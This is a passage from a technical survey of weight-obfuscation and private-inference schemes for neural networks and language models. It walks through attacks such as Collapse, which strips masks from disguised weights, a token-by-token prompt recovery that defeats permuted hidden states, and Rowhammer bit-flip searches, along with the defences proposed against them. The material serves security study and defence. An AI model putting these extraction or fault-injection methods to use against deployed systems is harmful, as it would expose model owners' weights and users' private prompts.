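Low-rank masks can strongly protect data that the attacker knows nothing about. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies a user who sends two masked matrices to an untrusted server and draws new masks for every multiplication. The matrix entries belong to a finite field, so arithmetic wraps around as it does in LWE, and there are no large or small directions for SVD to find.

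If every entry is an independent, random 0 or 1, a mask of rank 10 keeps the server's chance of guessing any given entry below 50.05%, however much computing power it has. For n × n matrices and a mask of rank r, the user's work grows as n²r, so small ranks need little computation. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other mask of the same rank can do much better, even if the user adds secret invertible transformations such as permutation and scaling.

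The guarantee weakens quickly if the server already knows something about the matrices. For entries of 0 and 1, the bound on the server's advantage contains the factor 2^(Δ/2 − r), where r is the rank and Δ is how far the matrices are from completely random, in bits. Every two bits of prior knowledge therefore cancel one unit of rank. A 768 × 768 matrix of zeros and ones contains 589,824 bits, but even the maximum rank of 768 offsets only 1,536 bits of prior knowledge. An attacker who has the public checkpoint knows far more than that about a model fine-tuned from it. The bound doesn't apply directly to ArrowCloak, which uses decimal numbers and keeps the same mask for many inputs, but it shows why weights are harder to hide this way than random data.

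In *MOSAIC*, the preprint that criticised the LWE argument, Cohen and colleagues describe a scheme that combines low-rank factors with additional noise. It is designed to be secure against attackers with limited computing power, and it recovers the result only approximately. ArrowCloak has no independent noise of this kind.

The extra protection takes a lot of hardware. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of *MOSAIC*'s code running in its faster mode. The masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes, so the test needed three untrusted data-centre GPUs as well as a trusted one. The untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 22 for the single untrusted GPU in the competing system. The two systems offer different guarantees, so these times aren't directly comparable. Both also assume a trusted GPU, which the phones and desktop computers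 ArrowCloak was designed for don't have.

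## Changing the secret transformation between inferences

ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised copy of the weights. Several designs give the attacker many copies, because the TEE replaces its secret transformation every few inferences. Designers use this practice, called key refresh, to stop an attacker from collecting enough observations under one key to recover it. Saini and colleagues exploited the lack of key refresh in their attack on precomputed noise.

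Changing the secret transformation does not change the underlying weights, so each new transformation gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Extra views don't help against good encryption, because the attacker learns nothing useful even from a thousand encrypted copies. But an obfuscation that leaks part of the weights may leak a different part each time the transformation changes.

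Suppose a private column is (2, 3, 4). The first transformation masks the third number by adding 5, giving (2, 3, 9). The next masks the first number by adding 5, then doubles the column, giving (14, 6, 8). An attacker who sees both results and knows which number was masked each time can read the 2 and 3 directly from the first. The middle number is unmasked in both and went from 3 to 6, so the second transformation must have doubled the column. The last number is therefore 8/2 = 4, and the attacker has recovered the whole column, which neither result alone would have revealed.

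An attacker could average out even full-sized random masks if the TEE kept replacing them. The average of T views is the private weights plus the average mask, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If each mask were ten times as large as the weights, the average mask would be a tenth of their size after 10,000 refreshes.

Fresh keys are better suited to data that change. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) uses them to hide the numbers a language model computes from a prompt, which change with each prompt.

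### LoRO's low-rank masks

In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed a refreshed scheme based on low-rank masks. They first attacked earlier defences using a public checkpoint. They matched disguised weights to public ones to undo permutations, compared the spread of the two sets to undo scaling, and looked for anomalies in the gradients to find weights altered by an additive mask. They concluded that a defence should change every weight, which requires a dense mask.

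A dense mask of independent random numbers takes too much memory as well as too much computation. Xiong and colleagues say a typical edge device has at most 128 megabytes of secure memory, while the masks for a model with 7 billion weights could take up several gigabytes. Moving the masks in and out of secure memory would greatly slow the model.

LoRO builds its mask from two thin matrices, A and B, with r columns each:

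L = ABᵀ

The mask changes every weight, but the TEE can remove its effect by computing (XA)Bᵀ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and r = 2, this takes 1,024 times fewer multiplications than multiplying by the full matrix. LoRO also reuses a few thin matrices to make the masks for all layers, so it needs only tens of megabytes of secure memory.

Xiong and colleagues report that inference took 1.49 times as long with their defence as without protection, and 112 times as long when the entire model ran inside the TEE. When they attacked their defence, the surrogate models were 0.94 times as accurate as those of an attacker with no access to the weights. For earlier defences, this ratio was at least 3.37. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the attacker without access must have scored below 30% on at least some tasks, so that baseline may have been weak. The attack also did not include a step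 for finding a low-rank mask.

### One formula for four disguises

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

- W is the protected weight matrix.
- S is a sparse mask, a matrix that is zero almost everywhere. NNSplitter's few hundred wrong weights form a sparse mask. An earlier scheme, Magnitude, masks about 1% of the weights.
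- L is a low-rank mask, like LoRO's.
- D is a diagonal matrix that scales each column.
- Π is a permutation matrix that reorders the columns.

| Scheme | Disguises used | Key refresh |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | S | No |
| Magnitude | S | No |
| LoRO | L | Yes |
| TransLinkGuard | Π | No |
| Soter | D | Yes |
| TSQP | D | No |
| ArrowCloak | L, D and Π | Yes |

A defender can apply these four disguises in any order, as many times as they like, and the result still fits the formula. For example, they might scale the columns, add a low-rank mask, permute, add a sparse mask and scale again:

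((WD₁ + L₁)Π₁ + S₁)D₂ = WD₁Π₁D₂ + L₁Π₁D₂ + S₁D₂

The proof simplifies each term. Swapping two columns and then doubling the first gives the same result as doubling the second and then swapping, so the defender could have done all the scaling before the permutation. The two scalings then combine into a single matrix D, and the first term becomes WDΠ₁. Taking DΠ₁ outside the brackets gives

(W + S + L)DΠ₁

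Here S and L are the original masks, rescaled and reordered, so the sparse mask keeps the same number of non-zero entries and the low-rank mask keeps the same rank. If the defender adds several masks of the same kind, they combine into one mask that may have more non-zero entries or a higher rank, in which case the TEE has to do more work to remove it.

The formula covers schemes that disguise either the columns or the rows of the matrix, but not both at once. It describes only the stored weights and leaves out other protections, such as the layers that Soter keeps in the TEE.

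### Lining up the columns

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack called Collapse against the whole formula. The attacker records several views of each weight matrix, made with different keys, but otherwise follows the protocol, so the TEE can't detect the attack by checking the GPU's answers. In the main version of the attack, S stays fixed while L, D and Π change at each refresh.

The attacker must first match the columns in one view to those in another. They do this by computing the rank, which is the number of independent directions. For example, three arrows lying flat on a table have a rank of at most 2, because any direction on the table is a combination of two others.

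Suppose each low-rank mask has rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two views. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, all 64 disguised columns are combinations of those 32, two directions from the first mask and two from the second. The count is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. Scaling and reordering don't affect it. Each column in the second set that has no match in the first adds one to the count, up to the maximum of 64:

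| Private columns in common | Independent directions |
|---|---|
| 32 | 36 |
| 31 | 37 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 4 or fewer | 64 |

The attacker starts with two random sets and replaces columns in the second set one at a time, keeping each replacement that lowers the count. When the count reaches 36, the two sets contain the same private columns, but the attacker doesn't yet know which columns match. The attacker then removes one column from each set and counts again. The count falls to 35 if the two removed columns match and stays at 36 if they don't. To match the matrix's remaining columns, the attacker adds a new column to each set. A matching pair raises the count to 37, and any other pair raises it to 38.

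Two random sets of 32 from BERT-Base's 768 columns usually share only one or two, too few to affect the count. For this model, Zhou and colleagues suggest sets of 80, which share about eight columns on average. The count then detects an overlap in about 94% of random draws.

The method depends on precise arithmetic. Phone models often store weights in 8 or 4 bits, and rounding each new view separately would add small errors that make the count less clear. Zhou and colleagues report no tests at such low precision.

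### Removing the masks with four views

An attacker with four aligned views can find the low-rank masks by working with two views at a time. They take the same four columns from both views, which gives eight disguised columns that are combinations of four private columns and four mask directions. Another four columns from the same two views give eight more, which combine different private columns with the same four mask directions. The directions common to both groups are therefore the mask directions.

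Removing these directions also removes the part of the private weights that lies along them. The other two views have masks in different directions, so they supply the missing part, as the second view did in the small example. The attacker solves linear equations for each column to find its mask and relative scale. This leaves W + S, with the columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales.

An attacker does not need a public checkpoint to align the views or remove the low-rank masks. In principle, they could therefore remove these masks even from a model trained from scratch, although they would still have to deal with the permutation and scales.

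ArrowRevelio works with a single view, but it relies on the mask being much larger than the weights and has to use public values in the masked directions. Collapse avoids both limitations. A defender could keep every new mask in the same two directions, but this would hide the weights from Collapse in only those two directions out of 768.

Masks of higher rank would be a bigger obstacle to the attack. The procedure for finding the masks needs 6r independent directions, where r is the rank of each mask, so it can't work above rank 128 on a matrix with 768 rows. But by the earlier count for BERT-Base, removing masks of rank 128 already requires the TEE to do a quarter as much computation as running every protected multiplication itself.

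### Finishing with the public checkpoint

In the last stage, the attacker matches the cleaned columns to those of the public checkpoint by cosine similarity, as ArrowMatch does. They then estimate each column's scale and look for weights that still differ from the public values by an unusual amount. The sparse mask probably changed these weights, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, they fine-tune the assembled model on at most 1% of the amount of labelled data the owner used.

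A defender could refresh the sparse mask too. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacker repeat the counts on small random selections of rows. A selection with no masked entries gives the normal count, while a masked entry usually raises it. Comparing many selections would show the attacker which entries the mask had changed.

They report no measurements of this version, and whether it works probably depends on how sparse the mask is. A test with 160 rows and 80 columns from each view covers 25,600 entries. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of entries, so about 60% of such selections would contain no masked entries. Magnitude changes about 1%, so a selection would contain 256 masked entries on average and would almost never be free of them. An attacker with the public checkpoint might still be able to match columns directly, since a sparse mask usually changes their directions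 only slightly.

### What Collapse recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, using BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two versions of Qwen2.5, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. They applied only the weight disguise from each scheme, without the rest of its system. The table compares Collapse with fine-tuning the disguised weights directly. An attacker with the plain weights averaged 91.11%, and one with only the public checkpoint and the same labelled data averaged 62.51%.

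| Disguise | Fine-tuning the disguised weights | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four disguises | 39.69% | 89.97% |

All 60 surrogates came within three percentage points of the attacker who has the plain weights. NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard have no low-rank mask, so attacking them takes only the last stage. Refreshing the key helps the attacker against only two of the published schemes in this test, LoRO and ArrowCloak.

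Each result comes from a single random seed, so the small differences between defences mean little. Most of the scores on the two-answer tasks are multiples of 1/512, which suggests that each test used about 500 examples. At 91% accuracy, that sample size alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

The baseline for an attacker without access to the weights also looks too low. BERT-Base scored only 58.20% on film reviews after fine-tuning on 1% of the data, about 670 labelled reviews. The smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 51.17%, about the same as guessing. Better fine-tuning would probably narrow the gap between this attacker and Collapse.

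The recovered weights are stronger evidence. In three runs against all four disguises on BERT-Base, Collapse aligned every column across the views and later returned each to its original position. Its estimate of the low-rank mask was 99.97% accurate on average by Zhou and colleagues' measure, and it found 99.22% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

### Mixing rows and columns

Permutation and scaling keep each private column separate. Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns together in random pairs instead. For two columns u and v, the TEE might release

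u + v and 2u + 3v

Suppose that, for some input, the correct results for u and v are 5 and 3. The GPU returns 8 and 19, and the TEE recovers 3 × 8 − 19 = 5 and 19 − 2 × 8 = 3. Recovering each result takes only a few operations, however long the columns are.

They also mix the rows. In matrix form, the TEE sends the GPU

XM₁ and M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂

where M₁ and M₂ are secret mixing matrices. M₁ cancels in the product, and the TEE removes the remaining disguises. The mixing matrices and their inverses are mostly zeros, so using them takes little arithmetic.

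Against this defence, Collapse's surrogates averaged 62.23% accuracy over nine combinations of model and task, almost the same as the attacker without access to the weights. Individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times that attacker's accuracy. If an attacker discarded the recovered weights for each combination where they lowered accuracy, the average would be 65.64%, about three points higher than without access to the weights, although some of that difference could be chance.

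Zhou and colleagues tested only the original version of Collapse, which looks for separate columns, and they do not claim general security. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop. An attacker who knew about the mixing could adapt. If the defence mixed only columns, they could compare each disguised column with all 294,528 pairs of public columns. The row mixing hinders this comparison, but the attacker also sees the mixed inputs, XM₁. They can choose the prompts and use the public checkpoint to estimate X, which might reveal M₁. Trying such an adapted attack would test the repair much better.

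### Time spent around the GPU

Zhou and colleagues timed one transformer block of BERT-Base on an input of 768 tokens. The times below are in milliseconds and combine the block's attention and feed-forward parts.

| | ArrowCloak | All four disguises | Row and column mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the disguise | 67 | 62 | 139 |
| GPU computation | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Moving data | 390 | 321 | 312 |
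| Recovering results in the TEE | 461 | 467 | 447 |
| Total | 923 | 856 | 903 |

GPU computation takes only about 0.5% of the total time with the new defence. The mixing more than doubles the time to apply the disguise, but the total is still 20 milliseconds lower than ArrowCloak's, mainly because moving data took less time. Mixing doesn't obviously reduce the amount of data to move, so this advantage may not be meaningful.

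At 903 milliseconds per block, BERT-Base's 12 blocks would take nearly 11 seconds. The prototype runs Python inside the TEE and exchanges data with the GPU through sockets, so a better implementation could be much faster. The comparison doesn't include a block that runs entirely in the TEE, so it doesn't show whether using the GPU saves any time. Outside a TEE, an ordinary desktop processor can do the block's weight multiplications, about 5.4 billion, in well under a second. The benefit of offloading is clearer for larger models, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT2-XL.

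Refreshing the key takes extra time because the TEE has to disguise every weight again and send the new matrices to the GPU. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, each refresh moves 14 gigabytes.

### Confidential GPUs

If the GPU has its own TEE, the defender doesn't need to disguise the weights. A confidential GPU keeps its memory private from the machine's owner and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine. How much time this adds depends heavily on the software and the workload.

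*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced language-model throughput by about 1–3% with careful configuration and by 30–40% with standard software settings. It did not affect the GPU's computing speed or usable memory. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent measurement would be useful.

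Part of the overhead is a fixed delay for each operation that involves the host processor, and large batches spread that delay over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on Nvidia's H200, where the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches and falls as they grow. A customer who runs one short prompt at a time is therefore likely to see a larger slowdown than a busy server.

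Loading models is slower too, because the system has to encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100's memory. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, so turning it on reduced throughput by about 31–41%.

Where this hardware is available, it seems a better choice than light obfuscation because its security doesn't depend on hiding patterns in the weights. It does depend on the hardware being secure, and Zhou and colleagues cite several attacks that have extracted weights or inputs by observing memory or data traffic.

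Many phones and ordinary computers don't have a confidential GPU. For phones, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose letting Arm TrustZone, the TEE on many phones, take turns with the rest of the system in using the neural processor. The neural processor can then compute with the real weights while the TEE protects them.

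## Hidden states permuted to protect prompts from the model's host

This section is about protecting the text of prompts sent to a cloud company, rather than the model's weights as before. A law firm, for example, may want help from a language model too large for its own computers, without letting the company that hosts the model read its documents. The host often has the weights legitimately, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

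The host can run most of a language model without seeing the words of the prompt. Between layers, the model represents each token as a hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and a protocol could give the host only those. But the host can reconstruct the text from unprotected hidden states. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports reconstruction accuracy above 90% for two of its three attacks, with the early layers revealing the most.

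Cryptography can hide the hidden states, but it is slow. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one run of BERT-Base takes 881 seconds under a standard cryptographic system, with nearly all of that time spent sending data between computers. Permutation is a faster substitute, in which another party computes on hidden states whose numbers are in a secret order.

### Computing on shuffled numbers

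As in TransLinkGuard, reordering the rows of each weight matrix to match the hidden state cancels the permutation. Activation functions such as GELU act on each number separately, so the order doesn't matter. Normalisation divides the numbers by a measure of their typical size, which doesn't depend on their order. For example, the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) have the same root mean square, √3. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, combines the scores only through a sum, which is also the same in any order. A transformer can therefore run on shuffled hidden states without losing accuracy.

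Attention causes a leak, however. It compares tokens by multiplying two matrices, Q and K, which contain a list of numbers for each token. If the same secret permutation π has reordered both, the product is

(Qπ)(Kπ)ᵀ = Qππ⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

Multiplying the permuted queries by the permuted keys cancels the permutation, so whoever does the multiplication sees the true attention scores. STIP, a permutation scheme that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, has this weakness. Luo and colleagues applied existing attacks to intermediate values that such schemes expose and recovered one passage word for word.

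### Who sees what in PermLLM and Centaur

Two later schemes combine permutation with secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits each number into random parts. To share the number 7, for example, one party might hold 62 and another 45, which add up to 107 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. Neither part alone reveals anything about the number. If both parties triple their parts, they hold shares of 21, so they can do additions and multiplications by known weights using only the parts they already have. Applying GELU to each part doesn't produce shares of the result, so at the non-linear steps both schemes reveal the real numbers in a shuffled order.

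In *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model's provider and the user run the protocol together, using random numbers that a third party prepares in advance. At each non-linear step, the provider chooses a permutation, and the user receives the shuffled values and applies the function. For normalisation and softmax, the provider chooses a separate secret order for the numbers in each row and another for the rows themselves. PermLLM took about 3 seconds per token with the 6-billion-weight model ChatGLM-6B over a fast connection, compared with several minutes for earlier cryptographic systems.

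Centaur involves the model's developer, a cloud platform and the client who owns the prompt. The developer permutes the weights and gives them to the cloud. The client splits the prompt into two shares, one for the developer and one for the cloud. At a non-linear step, the developer sends its share to the cloud, which adds the two shares and gets the hidden state in a secret order.

| Party | Weights | Prompt | Sees permuted hidden states |
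|---|---|---|---|
| PermLLM, provider | Owns them | Random shares | No |
| PermLLM, user | Masked | Owns it | Yes |
| Centaur, developer | Owns them | Random shares | No |
| Centaur, cloud | Permuted | Random shares | Yes |
| Centaur, client | None | Owns it | No |

Both schemes assume that every party follows the protocol. Centaur also assumes that the developer and the cloud don't work together, because adding their shares together would reveal the prompt. Luo and colleagues report that Centaur is as accurate as the unprotected model and runs 5 to 30 times as fast as purely cryptographic systems.

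The argument that the permutation is secure rests largely on the number of possible orders. Zheng and colleagues argue that this number is almost infinite for a hidden state with thousands of elements. Luo and colleagues calculate that 1,280 numbers can be ordered in about 2¹¹³⁷² ways. They also tried three existing reconstruction attacks on GPT-2 Large. The most successful scored 91% on a measure of text overlap when the intermediate values were in their normal order. With Centaur's permutations, it scored 6.4%, close to the 3.9% for a random baseline.

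### Testing one token at a time

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an attack that recovers the prompt without searching for the permutation. The attacker has the model's weights and sees the permuted hidden states at one layer. Their preprint *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) gives the details.

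Most current language models process text in one direction, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. To find the first token, the attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model and keeps the one that produces the observed hidden state at position 1. They then try every possible second token after it, and so on to the end of the prompt.

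With V tokens in the vocabulary and N in the prompt, this takes at most V × N runs of the model, although there are Vᴺ possible prompts. Google's Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million runs, while there are about 10²⁷⁰ possible prompts of that length.

If the numbers are in a secret order, the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them. In this example the vocabulary has three tokens and each hidden state has three numbers. The attacker observes (0, 3, −2) at position 1 and (2, −3, 1) at position 2, each in its own secret order.

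| Candidate | Hidden state at position 1 | Sorted | Hidden state at position 2, after "pay" | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | (3, 0, −2) | **−2, 0, 3** | (2, 2, −5) | −5, 2, 2 |
| Ann | (2, −1, 4) | −1, 2, 4 | (−3, 1, 2) | **−3, 1, 2** |
| now | (1, 5, −1) | −1, 1, 5 | (4, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 4 |

The observed lists sort to −2, 0, 3 and −3, 1, 2, so the prompt is "pay Ann". The attacker needed six runs to find this, without trying any of the 36 possible pairs of orders.

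A defender can also shuffle the tokens' positions, as PermLLM does. The attacker then compares each candidate with every unmatched hidden state. This works because only one hidden state depends on the first token alone, only one on just the first two, and so on. The attacker makes more comparisons but doesn't have to run the model more often.

### Why the number of orders doesn't matter

Every permutation of a list gives the same sorted list, so sorting removes the effect of the secret permutation without revealing it. Pal, Choi and colleagues note in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that 1,000 numbers have about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. Sorting them takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.

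The number of possible keys determines how long it would take to try them all, which matters only if the attacker has no faster method. 35 numbers can be ordered in more ways than there are 128-bit keys, yet shuffling them leaves every value visible. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but people solve such ciphers as puzzles by counting letters.

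A better measure is how much the attacker can still learn after the permutation. Picking one token out of 256,000 takes only 18 bits, which a sorted list of thousands of numbers can easily provide. Longer hidden states can be permuted in more ways, but they also give the attacker more numbers for telling tokens apart. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that permutation exposes the set of values, but consider this safe in practice when the set is large enough.

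STIP and Centaur also rely on a theorem about distance correlation, a statistic that measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. The theorem implies that, averaged over random weights, a permuted hidden state has a lower distance correlation with the input than a random weighted sum of the input, which is a single number. The designers concluded that permuted states reveal less about the input than that one number does.

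Thomas and colleagues object that one number may be enough to identify a token. If each token produces a different number, the attacker can look up the number in a list, however weak the statistical relationship between numbers and tokens looks. They prove that a pair of variables with a lower distance correlation can be easier to reconstruct than a pair with a higher one. The theorem they criticise also treats each token separately, so it misses the dependence on earlier tokens that lets the attacker work through the prompt in order.

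### Results on Gemma and Llama

The same token doesn't always produce exactly the same hidden state, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a match when the total difference between two lists falls below a threshold, which they set using 50 sample prompts. This works only if different tokens rarely produce nearly identical lists.

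They also sped up the search by using a language model to predict which tokens are likely to come next and trying those first. This reduced the average number of candidates per position from about 128,000 to about 100. Reusing the calculations for tokens already recovered made the attack about 20 times faster again. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes.

They tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at six layers, with 1,000 web passages of up to 50 tokens. The table gives the lowest and highest share of prompts that the attack recovered perfectly at any of those layers.

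| | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No permutation | 100% | 99.7–100% |
| Numbers and token positions both shuffled | 99.0–99.9% | 97.6–98.9% |

When the attack failed, which was rare, it usually still recovered much of the text. Some failures came from unusual formatting or accidentally repeated words, where the language model suggested a wrong token that was close enough to pass the threshold. A full search of the vocabulary would avoid these mistakes but take much longer. In a small test without permutation, the attack also worked on prompts of more than 200 tokens.

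The number of model runs the attack needs depends only on the vocabulary and the prompt. Using a larger model would therefore make each run slower but would not increase the number of runs.

### What the attack means for each scheme

Thomas and colleagues conclude that STIP, Centaur and PermLLM are all insecure. Their argument is convincing for STIP and Centaur. The cloud has access to both the permuted hidden states and the permuted weights. Permuting the weights preserves the model's function, so the cloud can run candidate tokens through the permuted model without recovering the original.

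The cloud lacks the embedding table, which turns each token into its starting list of numbers. In many models, this table is the same matrix that produces the output scores, and the cloud already has a permuted copy. When the two matrices differ, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the cloud could collect the starting lists from repeated requests. The recovery rates above come from permuting the hidden states of open models, so they don't measure how long this preparation would take.

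The conclusion about PermLLM is less convincing. In the protocol that Zheng and colleagues describe, the user, who already knows the prompt, receives the shuffled hidden states. The provider, who has the weights and might want to read the prompt, receives only random shares. The attack would threaten the prompt if a party with the weights did the non-linear steps instead.

PermLLM's permutation has to protect the provider's weights from the user. Thomas and colleagues' experiments don't test whether it does, because their attacker has the weights from the start. The huge number of possible permutations doesn't show that the weights are protected either, because a user can choose prompts and study the sorted values that come back.

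### Adding noise to the hidden states

Noise could make the sorted lists harder to match. Thomas and colleagues tried several versions on Gemma and scored the recovered text from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the score at the layer where the attack worked best and the model's performance on LiveBench, a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics.

| Change to the model | Score without permutation | Score with numbers and positions shuffled | Performance |
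|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Small random noise (σ = 0.01) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Larger random noise (σ = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random extra token at the start | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Adding a little noise barely slows the attack on its own but nearly stops it when combined with permutation. One likely reason is that sorting never increases the total difference between two lists and usually reduces it. The sorted lists for different tokens are therefore closer together, so less noise is enough to make an attacker mistake one for another.

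The result is promising because the small noise has no measurable effect on performance. But Thomas and colleagues used the same matching method in every test, and they say an extension of the attack might still succeed. *Hidden No More* describes the attack as effective against various defences based on permutation and noise. An attacker who sees the same prompt several times with new noise could also average the sorted lists.

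### Splitting the prompt among several hosts

*Cascade* (2025) describes their own defence, which divides the hidden states among several computers so that each sees only some of the tokens. The weights need not be secret. The computers can still combine the attention results they need without any one of them holding all the hidden states.

Suppose one party sees only the hidden states at positions 3, 5 and 10. To match the one at position 3, it has to guess the first three tokens together, which takes up to V³ runs. Matching position 5 then takes up to V² runs, and position 10 up to V⁵. With Gemma's vocabulary, V⁵ is about 10²⁷. The party can't recover tokens after position 10 this way, because none of its hidden states depends on them.

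The protection is weaker than V⁵ suggests because an attacker would try likely phrases first. If each missing token took about 100 guesses, as in the earlier attack, five would take 100⁵, or ten billion, guesses. At the earlier attack's speed, that would take about eight years on one machine, or three days on a thousand. The gaps between a party's tokens need to be wide enough to make even this search impractical.

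Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade resists the extended attack when the tokens are divided in certain ways, and that it also resists attacks that train a model to reconstruct text. It is up to 100 times faster than cryptographic schemes and sends less than 1/150 as much data, but it has no cryptographic guarantee. It also depends on the hosts not sharing their hidden states, because they could use the original attack if they combined them all.

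### Covariant obfuscation

In March 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University proposed AloePri, a scheme that needs only one host (*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*). It transforms the prompt and the weights together so that the changes nearly cancel. It hides both the prompt and the response from a host that runs the model correctly but tries to read the client's data.

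The client starts by secretly renumbering the vocabulary. Suppose "pay", "Ann" and "now" are tokens 1, 2 and 3, and the client renumbers them 3, 1 and 2. The prompt "pay Ann" becomes 3, 1. The client has also moved the rows of the embedding table to match, so row 3 contains the embedding for "pay". If the model answers with token 2, the client reads it as "now".

Renumbering alone would be easy to undo with a public checkpoint, since the host could match the rows of the two embedding tables much as ArrowMatch matches columns. AloePri therefore adds random noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret invertible matrices throughout the model. Write x for the prompt, θ for the weights and f for the original model. The condition for covariant obfuscation is

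E[d(f̃(φₓ(x), φ_θ(θ)), φ_y(f(x, θ)))] ≤ e

Here φₓ, φ_θ and φ_y disguise the prompt, weights and answer, f̃ is the computation on the disguised values, and d measures the distance between two answers. Running the disguised model on the disguised prompt must give nearly the same result as disguising the correct answer, with an average error of at most e.

Lin and colleagues consider attackers who look for weaknesses in the transformation, train a model to reverse it, or count how often each disguised token appears. Counting is a threat because the renumbering works like a letter-substitution cipher with a very large alphabet. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights, the attacks they tested recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5%, and the model ran at about its normal speed. Several earlier methods that disguise only the data lost more than 30% in accuracy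 and still let attackers recover over half the tokens.

These are the designers' own results, and the attack on hidden states suggests another test. The host could give the disguised model one token at a time and sort the probabilities it assigns to the next token, then do the same with the public checkpoint and match the sorted lists. Renumbering changes the order of the probabilities but not their values. AloePri's noise would make the lists harder to match, perhaps impossible, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that the two models often give similar probabilities.

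If the renumbering is fixed, a host that obtains the leaked text of one conversation also learns the disguised number of every token in it, and can recognise those tokens in later prompts. Standard instructions at the start of each conversation could reveal some of these numbers without a leak.

Replacing the key means transforming the whole model again. At one byte per weight, the client would have to prepare and upload about 671 gigabytes. Clients with different keys can't share a disguised model, so a host with ten such clients would need ten copies. Lin and colleagues report normal running speed, but this doesn't account for the extra storage or the efficiency the host loses when it can't process different clients' prompts together.

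## Disguised weights against memory bit-flip attacks

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker who already knows a model's weights tries to ruin a copy that someone else is running. The attacker uses gradients to find the few stored bits that would do the most damage if changed, then flips them through a fault in the memory hardware.

Bit-flip attacks usually use Rowhammer. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row drains charge from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can do this from an ordinary program on the same machine, without permission to write to the model's memory. According to *GPUHammer* (2025), such attacks are practical on GPU memory too.

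### One bit in an 8-bit weight

A quantised model typically stores each weight as an 8-bit integer. In the standard format, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a shared scale of 0.008, the integer 38 represents a weight of 0.304.

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Integer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00100110 | 38 | 0.304 |
| Lowest | 00100111 | 39 | 0.312 |
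| Second highest | 01100110 | 102 | 0.816 |
| Top | 10100110 | −90 | −0.720 |

Flipping a weight's top bit moves it by 128 steps, compared with one step for the lowest bit. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers' searches almost always pick top bits.

### Finding the bits and hitting them

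Rakin, He and Fan published the standard search for the most damaging bits to flip in 2019. The attacker runs a small batch of test images, such as 128, through a private copy of the model and computes how fast the error grows with each stored bit. They try flipping the most sensitive bit in each layer, keep the flip that raises the error most, and repeat. In a comparison in *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), 20 flips reduced a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.71% to 10.90%, about the same as guessing.

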